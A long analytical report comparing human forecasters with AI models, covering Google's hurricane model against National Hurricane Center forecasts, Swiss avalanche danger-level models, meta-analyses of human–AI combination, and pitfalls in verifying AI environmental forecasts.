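In the Atlantic, Google's model was more accurate than the official forecast up to three days ahead. At four days the two were nearly equal, and at five days the official forecast was a little better. In the eastern Pacific the two were equally accurate for the first day and a half, and then the model was more accurate. Its errors were 27% smaller than the official forecast's at four days and 22% smaller at five.

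Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the NHC in the Atlantic, which is a fair description of the difference in skill. At 72 hours, the model had a skill of 77% and the official forecast 72%, both far better than the simple statistical baseline. The difference looks larger when the errors in miles are compared directly, because the model's were 15–18% smaller than the official ones from 24 to 72 hours.

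In June 2026 the National Hurricane Center still told the public that its official forecasts have smaller average errors than any individual model. In 2025, its official track forecasts had smaller average errors than every individual model in the tables except Google's.

Forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, the errors of the official forecast and Google's model differed by no more than about one knot up to four days ahead. The official forecast was clearly better at 12 hours (an error of 6.1 knots against 7.1) and at five days (20.4 against 21.9), while the model was slightly better from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time, by between 0.7 and 2.7 knots. However, HCCA and another consensus aid, which uses a small neural network to combine four models, roughly matched the forecasters there.

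### Rapid intensification

A storm intensifies rapidly when its winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. People on the coast may go to bed expecting a tropical storm and wake up to a major hurricane, so a forecaster who can predict this is especially valuable.

The best evidence in favour of the NHC's forecasters is their record on storms that intensify rapidly. For such storms in 2023–25, the official forecast had a higher probability of detection and a higher critical success index than the models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, its intensity errors for these storms were also smaller than the models' at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, some consensus aids and regional hurricane models did better at the longer lead times, but there were few cases.

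But this comparison can't show that forecasters beat Google's model. It had no real-time forecasts to score in the first two of the three seasons, and Cangialosi and colleagues do not name it in their discussion of rapid intensification. For the Atlantic in 2025 alone, Cangialosi says in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* that the NHC "beat just about all of the models" in these cases, so at least one model may have done as well.

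The choice of storms may also favour the forecasters. The detection scores cover only storms that did intensify rapidly, so false alarms about other storms do not lower them. A forecaster who predicted rapid intensification too readily would score well. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology avoided this problem with extreme heat by scoring every day, including the mild ones.

The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, show how hard it is to separate the forecasters' contribution from the model's. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the National Hurricane Center predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm with 40-knot winds. The center gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Up to four days ahead, its intensity forecasts for Melissa had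 smaller errors than any model or forecasting aid.

However, the forecasters had help from AI in making those forecasts. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Google's model gave them the extra confidence to be uncharacteristically aggressive. Hogsett, who was still at the NHC, told the National Weather Service that the AI models had settled on Melissa's likely track and intensity very early. The forecasters may well have improved on the model's forecasts, but they might have been less aggressive without it.

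### The 2026 season

Google's model kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports running scores compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined up to 6 September. In these figures, the model's track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official forecasts at five days. The model and the NHC were about level on intensity, and HCCA was better than both. Franklin's figures leave out ECMWF's AI model, which predicted tracks well but badly underestimated how strong hurricanes would become.

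The 30% is not comparable with the Atlantic results for 2025, when the model was slightly behind at five days. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only 10 named storms in the Atlantic, including one hurricane, which did not form until October. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Franklin's September figures must therefore come largely from Pacific storms, and the model was already 22% ahead at five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

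On 16 October, Lowry reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that, by Franklin's scores, the model was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both ocean basins. All of these scores are preliminary. The NHC published its full verification of the 2025 season on 30 March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 are unlikely before spring 2027.

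A model can have a smaller average error than the official forecast and still be less helpful to people deciding what to do, as happened with Hurricane Lowell. The storm, which reached Category 5 over the Pacific, brushed the western Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September. In the last 72 hours of its approach, its path shifted well to the east, which put the islands at risk of a direct hit. Google's model had by far the smallest track errors for Lowell overall, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth, while the official forecast moved east gradually. Franklin also compared successive forecasts for the hours when Lowell would pass Hawaii, and judged that the NHC had settled on the right track sooner than the model and with steadier timing.

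Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October. The physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm striking farther west, near Louisiana or Mississippi. Lowry reports that the main American and European models forecast landfall at least a day later than it happened. More than three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and it also came closest to the right location. These results come from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leaving the NHC.

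The NHC moved its forecast only part of the way towards the AI models' track. At 11 a.m. on 7 October, about 58 hours before landfall, its forecast still lay west of both Google's model and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It still issued coastal watches that morning because the models on the eastern side predicted a stronger and faster storm. By 11 p.m. it was issuing warnings and giving more weight to Google's model and HCCA. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that the NHC's blended forecast of the storm's intensity was more accurate than that of Google's model.

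Google DeepMind published its own evidence in *Nature* in August. *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* (2026), by Ferran Alet and colleagues, tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. EconoTimes reports that the model's average track error at five days was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. eNCA describes the gain as about a day, meaning its three-day forecast is as good as a two-day forecast from earlier models. These comparisons are with other models, so they do not show whether a forecaster could have improved on the model's forecasts.

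The people who verify the forecasts have also worked on the model. *TCBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for cyclone forecasts, cites an earlier version of the *Nature* paper and lists Franklin, Hogsett, Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez among Alet's co-authors. Cangialosi and Martinez are also the first two authors of the NHC's verification report. This is no reason to dismiss the results, since a track error is a distance on a map that anyone with the forecasts and the best track can recalculate. The NHC's staff would also have reason to favour their own forecasts. An evaluation by people with no part in either forecast would still be useful.

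### Whether a steady forecast is worth some accuracy

Forecast consistency means that forecasts for the same hour change little from one cycle to the next. Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, so that officials don't have to keep reversing their evacuation orders.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared how much Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead changed from cycle to cycle in 2023–25. The NHC's official forecast was steadier and more accurate than HCCA and the American, European and British global models. The simple track average was about as accurate as the official forecast but less steady. The comparison did not include Google's model, so it is unclear whether that model's jumps during Hurricane Lowell were typical.

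A steadier forecast can also be more accurate. Suppose a model moves its predicted landfall 60 miles east overnight, and in past storms two-thirds of such a shift has lasted, on average. The forecaster's best estimate is then 40 miles east of the old position. If she moves her forecast there, it will be steadier than the model's and, on average, more accurate, because she has filtered out some noise.

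If the forecaster moves the official forecast only 20 miles east, she gives up some accuracy to keep it steady. She already expects to move it another 20 miles east later, but people living there don't know that. They may lose six or twelve hours of preparation before the official forecast reflects what she believes. The NHC could check its records for this problem. If one eastward shift in the official forecast tends to be followed by another, forecasters are moving too slowly. The gradual eastward shift for Lowell fits that pattern, but one storm is not enough to show that forecasters regularly do this.

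During Isaias, the NHC kept its predicted track west of the AI model's but still issued watches based on the eastern forecasts. People near Destin got an alert even though the official track had not fully shifted east. Treating warnings separately from the best estimate of the track may limit the damage when that estimate is wrong, which lets an agency be more cautious about moving the track.

A program could also keep the forecast track steady, by averaging Google's last two or three forecasts for the same hour or by capping how far the track can move in one cycle. To show that forecasters do this better, the NHC would have to compare them with such a program. Forecasters may be better at knowing when to stop smoothing. If a forecaster sees a storm's centre re-form 50 miles away, they should move the whole track at once, while a fixed rule would lag behind.

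### What the forecasters should be compared with

The results so far do not mean that the NHC should simply publish Google's forecast, partly because they may come from only a few storms. A storm that lasts ten days produces about 20 five-day forecasts that the NHC can later score, so the 49 five-day forecasts in the Pacific table could come from as few as three storms. Forecasts made six hours apart also tend to have similar errors. The tables give no margins of error, and a single badly forecast storm could reverse a small difference such as the one at five days in the Atlantic.

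Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. Google's model was ahead over much of the forecast period in two basins in 2025, and again in 2026 with different storms. But nobody could have known this in June 2025, when the model was new. Cangialosi points out that the best model often changes from one season to the next. An agency that always followed the previous season's best model would often have missed the current season's best.

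The official forecast is also not independent of Google's model, because the forecasters had seen the model's output. Their average errors mostly lay between the model's and HCCA's. The accuracy of the official forecast therefore partly reflects how forecasters use the AI model. If the official forecast is less accurate than the model, the forecasters' other sources and judgement have, on average, led them away from a better forecast. The AI model may also be part of the reason if the official forecast is more accurate than the older aids.

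There are signs that Google's model helped the forecasters. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, official track errors were the lowest on record at every lead time from one to five days. At 72 hours they were 32% below the average of the previous five years, while the simple baseline's errors were only 12% lower, so easier storms explain only part of the gain. The official forecast also beat HCCA at 72 hours, by 7% in the Atlantic and 8% in the eastern Pacific. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons combined, it was only about as accurate as the best consensus aids. The forecasters could use Google's model in 2025, but none of those aids included it.

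A fair test compares forecasters who use an AI model with an automatic blend that includes the same model. Otherwise, the forecasters get credit for improvements that come from the AI model. Even before AI, blends were hard to beat. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* reports that four of these blends, called consensus models, were close to the official intensity forecast in accuracy, or slightly better, at some lead times in 2024.

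The NHC's 2025 tables allow a rough version of this test for track forecasts. A program that always placed the storm halfway between Google's forecast and HCCA's would have an average error no greater than the average of the two models' errors. For example, if one forecast is 60 miles from the storm and the other is 100, the halfway point is at most 80 miles away, and it is closer if the forecasts err in different directions.

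At 72 hours in the Atlantic, this gives a ceiling of (66.5 + 87.4) / 2, or 77.0 nautical miles, compared with an official error of 81.4. The official error was above the ceiling in 14 of the 16 combinations of basin and lead time. In the other two, four days in the Atlantic and 12 hours in the eastern Pacific, the ceiling was slightly higher, so we can't tell from the tables whether the program or the forecasters did better. At four days in the eastern Pacific, the program would have beaten the forecasters by at least 11%, but in several other cases the guaranteed margin was under 2%.

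This is a demanding test because the two models were picked for being good after the season was over. But the rule is very simple and close to what the forecasters now do by hand. For Iselle they put the track between these same two forecasts, and for Isaias they gave both extra weight. For routine track forecasts, the 2025 figures therefore support Dawes's advice to use a formula to combine the inputs.

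The same calculation does not count against the forecasters on intensity, because the average of Google's and HCCA's errors was not below the official error at any lead time in either basin. A blend of the two forecasts might still have been more accurate than the official one, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. An agency that wanted to save its forecasters' time would do better to automate track forecasts first and leave intensity to the forecasters, especially when rapid intensification is possible.

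In April 2026, *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a Colorado research institute that works with the NHC, described work to add Google's model to both the simple consensus aids and HCCA. By 1 June the model was part of the simple averages for track and intensity, but the NHC did not yet list it as a member of HCCA. When all six members of the track average are available, Google's model gets only a sixth of the weight, however accurate it has been. A blend that weights models by their record, as HCCA does, should be harder for forecasters to beat. The abstract of the *Nature* paper, quoted in *WeatherNext*, reports that adding the model to a weighted consensus "substantially improves its skill".

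## Whether forecasters add information the model lacks

Google's model has predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the NHC's forecasters. A forecaster who is less accurate than a model can still improve on its predictions if she has information the model lacks, but she can lose that advantage by following the model too closely.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Suppose the river agency's forecaster and its flood tool both predict tomorrow's river level. Neither is biased, so their errors average to zero over time. They have the same error variance, σ², which is the average squared error. Its square root, σ, measures the typical error and is 30 cm here. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 1 if they always make the same error and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

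If the forecaster's error is e₁ and the tool's is e₂, the average of their forecasts has an error of (e₁ + e₂) / 2. The variance of a sum is the two variances added together plus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ². Halving the sum divides its variance by four, so

variance of the average = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average |
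|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5σ² | 21.2 cm |
| 0.2 | 0.6σ² | 23.2 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | 26.0 cm |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ² | 29.2 cm |
| 1 | σ² | 30.0 cm |

Averaging the forecaster's and the tool's forecasts cuts the typical error by almost 7 cm if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by less than 1 cm if the correlation is 0.9. A forecaster who starts from the tool's figure and adjusts it by a few centimetres will be close to the 0.9 case. If the tool's figure is 40 cm too high, hers will be about 40 cm too high as well, and averaging can't remove a shared error.

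The forecaster can improve on the tool's predictions even if she is less accurate than the tool. Suppose her typical error is 37.5 cm, a quarter larger than the tool's 30 cm. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, the plain average of the two predictions has a typical error of 26 cm, which is better than the tool's. If ρ is 0.9, the average has a typical error of 33 cm, and the agency would do better to use the tool alone. In general, her prediction should get some weight in the blend only if ρ is smaller than the tool's typical error divided by hers, which here is 30 / 37.5, or 0.8.

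### How Swiss avalanche forecasters work with a model

The Swiss avalanche service has tried to build independent opinions into its daily routine. The WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF) in Davos publishes a bulletin at 5 p.m. for the following 24 hours. The bulletin gives each region a danger level from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Each level above 1 has three sub-levels, marked with a minus, no sign or a plus, so 3+ is the upper end of level 3.

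The SLF's danger-level model starts from SNOWPACK, a physics-based program that simulates the layers of snow at more than 100 automatic weather stations. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then uses the simulated snow and the weather to estimate the probability of each danger level up to 4. The model learned from 20 years of danger levels that forecasters had assigned, according to *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025). A version trained on the levels as published reproduced the forecasters' habit of erring on the side of caution. The SLF's forecasters chose to test another version trained on levels that specialists had checked afterwards.

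The model's errors are therefore not fully independent of the forecasters'. Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher at the SLF, described a similar problem in an interview with Hartl (2025) in *World of Science*. A second SLF model, which predicts avalanches that are not triggered by people, reacts slightly late compared with radar detections. He thinks this is probably because it learned from human observers, who often notice an avalanche some time after it comes down.

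But the forecasters also have information that the model lacks. About 80 observers send in daily reports, and mountain guides and ski tourers add their own. If large avalanches have started to release, forecasters take this into account for the next day, while the danger-level model, as Techel told Hartl, "has no idea what avalanches have already occurred". He also told Bettzieche (2024), writing for the SLF's news service, that "the models make different mistakes to us". Under the formula, a second opinion must differ in this way to be useful.

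According to Ottmer (2022), in the winter of 2021–22 each of the three forecasters on duty assessed the danger independently, and they agreed on a joint forecast at a 3 p.m. briefing before consulting the model. Where the model differed from their forecast, they re-examined the forecast and sometimes changed it. They found the model especially useful for drawing the boundaries between regions with different danger levels.

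The SLF has since given the model a more formal role. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, describe software that converts the model's output into the same format as a forecaster's draft, averages all the drafts and presents the result as the starting point for discussion. Forecasters can exclude this "virtual forecaster" if they think it is wrong, for example because rain has fallen as high up as the weather stations. By February 2025, the discussion began from the median of three danger levels, two from forecasters and one from the model.

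A median gives the model little influence. If both forecasters propose 3+ and the model gives 2, the median is 3+, and it would be the same if the model gave 4. The model can affect the median only when the forecasters disagree. The forecasters share their training, their data and years of joint briefings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated. Suppose that the model and each forecaster have the same error variance, σ², that the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and that each has a correlation of 0.2 with the model's. Averaging the two forecasters then gives an error variance of 0.9σ², while averaging one forecaster with the model gives 0.6σ². With these invented numbers, averaging with the model reduces a forecaster's error variance far more than averaging with a colleague does. Yet the model has no effect on the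 median when the colleagues agree, even if they have made the same mistake. The model's value may still influence the discussion that follows, but only if someone argues for it.

Winkler and colleagues compared the model with the published bulletin in the winter of 2023–24, before the software included the model. The two were within one sub-level of each other in 88% of cases, compared with 95% for two forecasters. Winkler and colleagues call 88% a good value. Some disagreement makes the model more useful as a second opinion, provided that it is right often enough when it disagrees.

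### Three winters of avalanches

Nobody can observe a danger level directly, so Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, tested forecasts against reported avalanches. Reports from the winters of 2022–23 to 2024–25 gave them 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 that people had triggered, including 386 that caught at least one person. They scored the bulletin and three models: the danger-level model, the natural-avalanche model and an instability model, which estimates whether a skier could set off a slab. They used only predictions that the models had made in real time, at 3 p.m. for noon the next day. Gaps in those predictions reduced the usable natural avalanches to between 1,960 and 2,660, depending on the model, and the human-triggered ones to just over 1,000.

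Reports of avalanches are incomplete, and people rarely report slopes that did not slide. Techel and colleagues therefore chose 709 points across the Swiss Alps to represent ordinary conditions and recorded the danger level each forecast gave them every day. They divided the number of avalanches at each level by the number of these daily records at that level. This event ratio should rise with the probability of an avalanche, though the two are not equal. Suppose a forecast has 10,000 daily records at level 2, where 20 avalanches occur, and 5,000 at level 3, where 40 occur. The event ratio rises fourfold, from 0.002 to 0.008. The ratio rises steeply with danger level if a forecast can tell dangerous conditions from safe ones, and does not rise if the forecast assigns levels at random.

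To make each model comparable with the bulletin, they sorted its probabilities into groups the same size as the bulletin's sub-levels. For example, if the bulletin rated 36% of the reference points as level 1, the lowest 36% of the model's predictions formed its first group.

For natural avalanches, the bulletin's event ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 from one sub-level to the next, compared with 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 1.63 for the instability model. From the lowest group to the highest, the ratio rose more than 1,200-fold for the bulletin, 1,163-fold for the danger-level model and 286-fold for the instability model. For avalanches triggered by people, the factor from one sub-level to the next was between 1.53 and 1.67 for the bulletin, and 1.46 and 1.48 for the two models tested.

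Techel and colleagues report that the forecasters' advantage was small but statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the natural-avalanche model (p = 0.08). The size of the advantage is a better guide than its significance, because the researchers applied a rank test to results from 100 random resamples of the data. This test treats each resample as new evidence, so with enough resamples even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

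Some features of the method probably understated the forecasters' skill. The bulletin names the elevations and slope directions where the danger is greatest, and Techel and colleagues assumed that the danger was exactly one level lower everywhere else, which is a crude approximation. Also, many skiers stay at home when the bulletin warns of level 4, so they trigger fewer avalanches and the event ratio drops, which makes a correct warning look worse. The method may also have understated the models' skill, because grouping their predictions to fit the bulletin's categories may have blurred distinctions they could make.

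A larger problem is that the forecasters had seen the models' output. If the bulletin is slightly better than the danger-level model, the forecasters may have added what they knew from the field. Or they may have only combined three models, since a combination tends to beat any single model. They may even have had better drafts in mind and dropped some good decisions after seeing the model's output. All of these would produce the same published result, so it can't show how much the forecasters contributed.

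Researchers could answer the question by grouping the same records differently. They could take all the places and days where the models gave nearly the same predictions, and compare those rated 3 in the bulletin with those rated 2. If avalanches were more common where the rating was 3, the forecasters must have known something that the models' output didn't contain. The forecasters' access to that output couldn't explain the difference, because the output was nearly the same in both groups.

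Techel and colleagues conclude that a transition to machine-generated forecasts may be appropriate in a country with as many weather stations as Switzerland. They also suggest that models could provide a reliable basis for forecasts in remote regions with few observations. Forecasters there would have fewer field reports and so less to add. Swiss forecasters may also have less to add if the models start to receive avalanche detections from radar and other sensors, as Techel and colleagues recommend.

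### A winter without the model's influence

The danger-level model first ran live in the winter of 2020–21. Only one member of the warning team looked at its predictions, and that person used them to monitor the model's performance, not to prepare the bulletin. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues therefore chose that winter for their test. Over 138 days, the model gave the same danger level as the bulletin 70.4% of the time on the slopes where the bulletin's level applied. When the two differed, it was nearly always by one level, and the model's level was usually lower.

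This test avoids the problem of forecasters copying the model, but it uses the bulletin as the reference data, and the bulletin can be wrong. The bulletin is also coarse, because a regional forecast typically covers about 100 km² or more (Techel and Schweizer, 2017), so one danger level has to describe many different slopes. A model that agreed with every bulletin would reproduce every error in them and, by the formula, would have no value as a second opinion.

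The agreement rate between a model and the bulletin doesn't show which is more accurate. If they differ on 30 days out of 100, the agreement rate is 70% whether the bulletin was right on all 30 days or the model was. Forecasters would be right to ignore the model in the first case and to follow it in the second.

The model and the bulletin agreed less where the bulletin often warned of a persistent weak layer, a fragile layer buried in older snow that can stay dangerous for weeks after the last snowfall. They agreed more where new snow was often the main problem. The model's predictions depended mostly on how much snow had recently fallen or drifted, and measures of the snowpack's stability had much less effect. Near Davos in February 2021, the model's estimate fell quickly from about 3 to 1.5, while the bulletin's rating fell gradually from 3+ to 1 over the month.

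The forecasters seem to have known about a danger that the model could not detect. But they may instead have kept the level high for too long, because they could not be sure that the weak layer had healed and did not want to lower the warning the day before a fatal avalanche. Four years later, Techel told Hartl that the SLF still did not know which explanation was right. Avalanche records from such periods could help to decide. On days when the bulletin stays at 3 but the model has dropped to 2, avalanches should be about as common as on other level 3 days if the forecasters are right, and about as common as on level 2 days if the model is right.

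### Trusting a model too much or too little

A forecaster with valuable information still has to decide how far to trust the model. People can accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. They can also distrust an algorithm and reject its advice when that advice is better than their own judgement.

A forecaster who trusts a tool too much or too little wastes information. Suppose a river forecaster's judgement and a flood tool each have a typical error of 30 cm, and that their errors are unrelated. If she moves her forecast halfway towards the tool's, its typical error falls to 21 cm. If she trusts the tool too much and moves nine-tenths of the way, or trusts it too little and moves only a tenth, the typical error is 27 cm.

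Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, an organisation that knew which was better would have got better results by using only that one than by combining them.

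The average effect depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

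By that account, forecasters can help less as models improve. But most of the experiments, unlike forecasting, gave people little chance to learn when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and without telling them which answers had been right. In the ten papers that included such feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates are compatible with zero, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so this is only weak evidence that feedback helps.

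The difference was clearer when the AI explained its answers. Without feedback, people who received explanations did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.31), and with feedback they tended to do better (g = 0.30). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people may need to see some explanations turn out to be wrong before they can judge them. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues propose showing the SLF's forecasters which snow and weather measurements drove each prediction. Temperature forecasters learn within a day or two whether they were right to overrule a model, but avalanche forecasters often never find out, because a slope that doesn't slide may still have been unstable.

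More recent studies still show the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but that analysis was exploratory and the studies differed in many other ways. The 2026 results also provide little direct evidence about weather or avalanche models, because the selection rules excluded simple predictive models and classifiers.

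Forecasters worry about relying too much on AI. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, by McGovern, a meteorologist and computer scientist at the University of Oklahoma, summarises 29 interviews that Christopher Wirz and colleagues held with US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. Sixteen discussed a prototype AI tool for severe weather and 13 discussed one for coastal fog. They hoped mainly for practical benefits, including more accurate guidance, automatic correction of a model's recurring errors and a check on their own biases. They feared that AI would miss rare or extreme events, that colleagues would rely on it in conditions outside its training data, and that it might eventually replace them. One was "all in favor" of AI if it made the public more confident in forecasts.

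The interviews show what forecasters expected, but not how they behave on shift. Most of the tools now in operation were introduced after the interviews, so opinions may have changed. Studies by the same research group suggest that forecasters try a new tool on past cases and watch it in real time before they rely on it.

A spring 2024 test gives some evidence of the opposite mistake. At a US severe-weather testbed, forecasters and researchers rated week-ahead forecasts from three AI models and from the GFS, the American physics-based model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, best on four. McGovern reports that the participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures, probably because its maps contained more realistic detail. But smooth forecasts get better average error scores, so the participants may have had a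 good reason to value the detail.

### Whether to judge before seeing the model

A forecaster can write her own forecast before looking at the model or start from the model's output. The evidence moderately favours writing her own first, but nearly all of it is indirect.

A forecaster who writes her forecast before seeing the model's cannot copy its errors, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, stays as low as her information allows. A program can then combine the two forecasts in fixed proportions, which prevents her from trusting the model too much or too little. Berger and colleagues write that the benefit of statistically combining independent judgements from people and AI is well documented. The weaker results in the meta-analyses come mainly from systems in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These made up more than 95% of the systems in the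 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Some of those people may have formed an opinion before seeing the AI's input, so the review doesn't compare judging before seeing it with judging after.

The order matters most if the agency later averages the forecasts. In the river example with unrelated errors, averaging two independent forecasts gives a typical error of 21 cm. If the forecaster has already moved halfway towards the tool's figure, her forecast also has a typical error of 21 cm. But if a program then averages her forecast with the tool's, the tool gets three-quarters of the weight and the typical error rises to 24 cm. The SLF may have this problem to some extent. Its software treats the danger-level model as a separate opinion, but Techel told Hartl that forecasters use the other models while preparing their drafts, and all three models depend on the same snow simulations.

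Judging first also has the drawback that a forecaster who has committed herself to a figure may defend it against a model that is usually right. If the model is much more accurate than she is, the plain average gives her too much weight, and the agency should set the weights from past results instead. She also needs a way to override the blend when she has information the model lacks, such as a report that large avalanches have already come down. If she has to record the reason each time, the agency can later check whether the overrides helped.

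The SLF could directly test how seeing the models first affects forecasters' drafts. On randomly chosen days, one of the forecasters on duty would see the models before writing a draft and the other would not, and the software would keep both drafts. After several winters, researchers could compare the event ratios of the two sets of drafts, both alone and averaged with the model.

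## How AI tools are tested before they are relied on

A forecaster can judge how far to trust a tool only if somebody has measured its accuracy. Usually the developer does this and reports a score on past events. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. Even when the score is objective, the supplier can choose the measures, places and periods that make the forecast look best. An honest developer can also get a misleading score, often because the test events were in the training data.

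### Overlap between training and test data

Suppose the river agency's flood tool was trained on gauge records for 2005–2020, and the agency tests it on the same years at a gauge 10 km downstream that the developers left out. The test covers the same floods as the training records, because whenever the river rose at one gauge it rose at the other a few hours later. A tool that had only memorised past floods would therefore do well.

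Aitken and colleagues warn that testing an AI weather model against rain gauges is not fully independent if the model was trained on a reanalysis covering the same years. The two records come from different instruments but describe the same weather. Testing the model in another country doesn't help, because a model trained on global data up to 2022 has already learned from Kenya's weather up to 2022. They consider a test fully independent only if it uses years after the training period or forecasts issued in real time.

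Test data can also influence a tool through its developers' choices. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a flood tool, each with a true skill of 40%, and scores them all on the same held-out years. Luck shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations too high, so the team reports a skill of about 49% for the version it picks, even though no version learned from the test years. The team needs a further set of years that nobody looks at until the choice is final.

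An independent test of an AI weather model needs data from a year the model was not trained on, and few such years are available. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) supports a comparison of AI, physics-based and hybrid weather models, to which 11 forecasting centres have contributed. It uses ten-day forecasts from 2024 because many AI models train on data up to 2022, with some later data for fine-tuning (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*). The forecasts start every third day, for a total of 122. A single year contains few extreme events, and 2024 will no longer provide an independent test once developers train new models on it.

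In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), Nath, Sow and colleagues tested three Google models' rainfall forecasts for Africa, mainly on 2020–2025, although the models had been fine-tuned on data from 2016–2022. They accepted this overlap to get more years of test data, which is reasonable if the overlap helps the models only slightly. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the AI models' lead over the physics-based model shrinks after 2022, but the lead could also shrink because ECMWF gave the physics-based model a finer grid in 2023.

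### Landslide maps and neighbouring pixels

Training and test data can overlap in space as well as time. A landslide susceptibility map rates how readily each patch of ground could slide. Developers train the model on each patch's steepness, rock and vegetation, together with an inventory of past landslides mapped by geologists. To test it, they may randomly assign 80% of the map's pixels to training and 20% to testing.

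If a landslide covers 50 pixels and one of them is in the test set, the chance that the other 49 are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴⁹, which is practically zero. Nearly every test pixel therefore has another pixel from the same landslide in the training data, often right beside it. A program could get most of the test right by copying the label of the nearest training pixel, without using any information about slopes.

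Developers can avoid this by holding back whole areas for testing. If they train on three valleys and test on a fourth, the copying program has nothing nearby to copy, so its score falls sharply. A model that has learned which combinations of slope and rock tend to fail may still do well. Reporting both scores would show how much of the random-split result came only from test sites being close to training sites.

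The better split depends on what the map is for. If a council wants to fill small gaps between slopes that geologists have already mapped, most of the pixels it cares about lie near known landslides, and testing on a separate valley would be too hard a test. If it wants a map of a valley nobody has surveyed, the random split gives almost no information about how accurate the map will be. A geologist can also judge whether the fourth valley is different enough from the other three. If it has the same rock and its landslides came from the same storm, it may be nearly as easy to predict as a pixel next to one used in training.

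### Scores that reward blur

A test on independent data can still favor the wrong kind of forecast. Most AI weather models learn by reducing the squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, summed over all the cells of a map. The table shows how squared error affects the double penalty for a misplaced storm. In this invented case, 100 mm of rain fell in cell A and none in cell B.

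| Forecast | Rain in A | Rain in B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in the right cell | 100 mm | 0 mm | 0 |
| Storm in the wrong cell | 0 mm | 100 mm | 100² + 100² = 20,000 |
| Rain spread over both cells | 50 mm | 50 mm | 50² + 50² = 5,000 |
| No rain | 0 mm | 0 mm | 100² = 10,000 |

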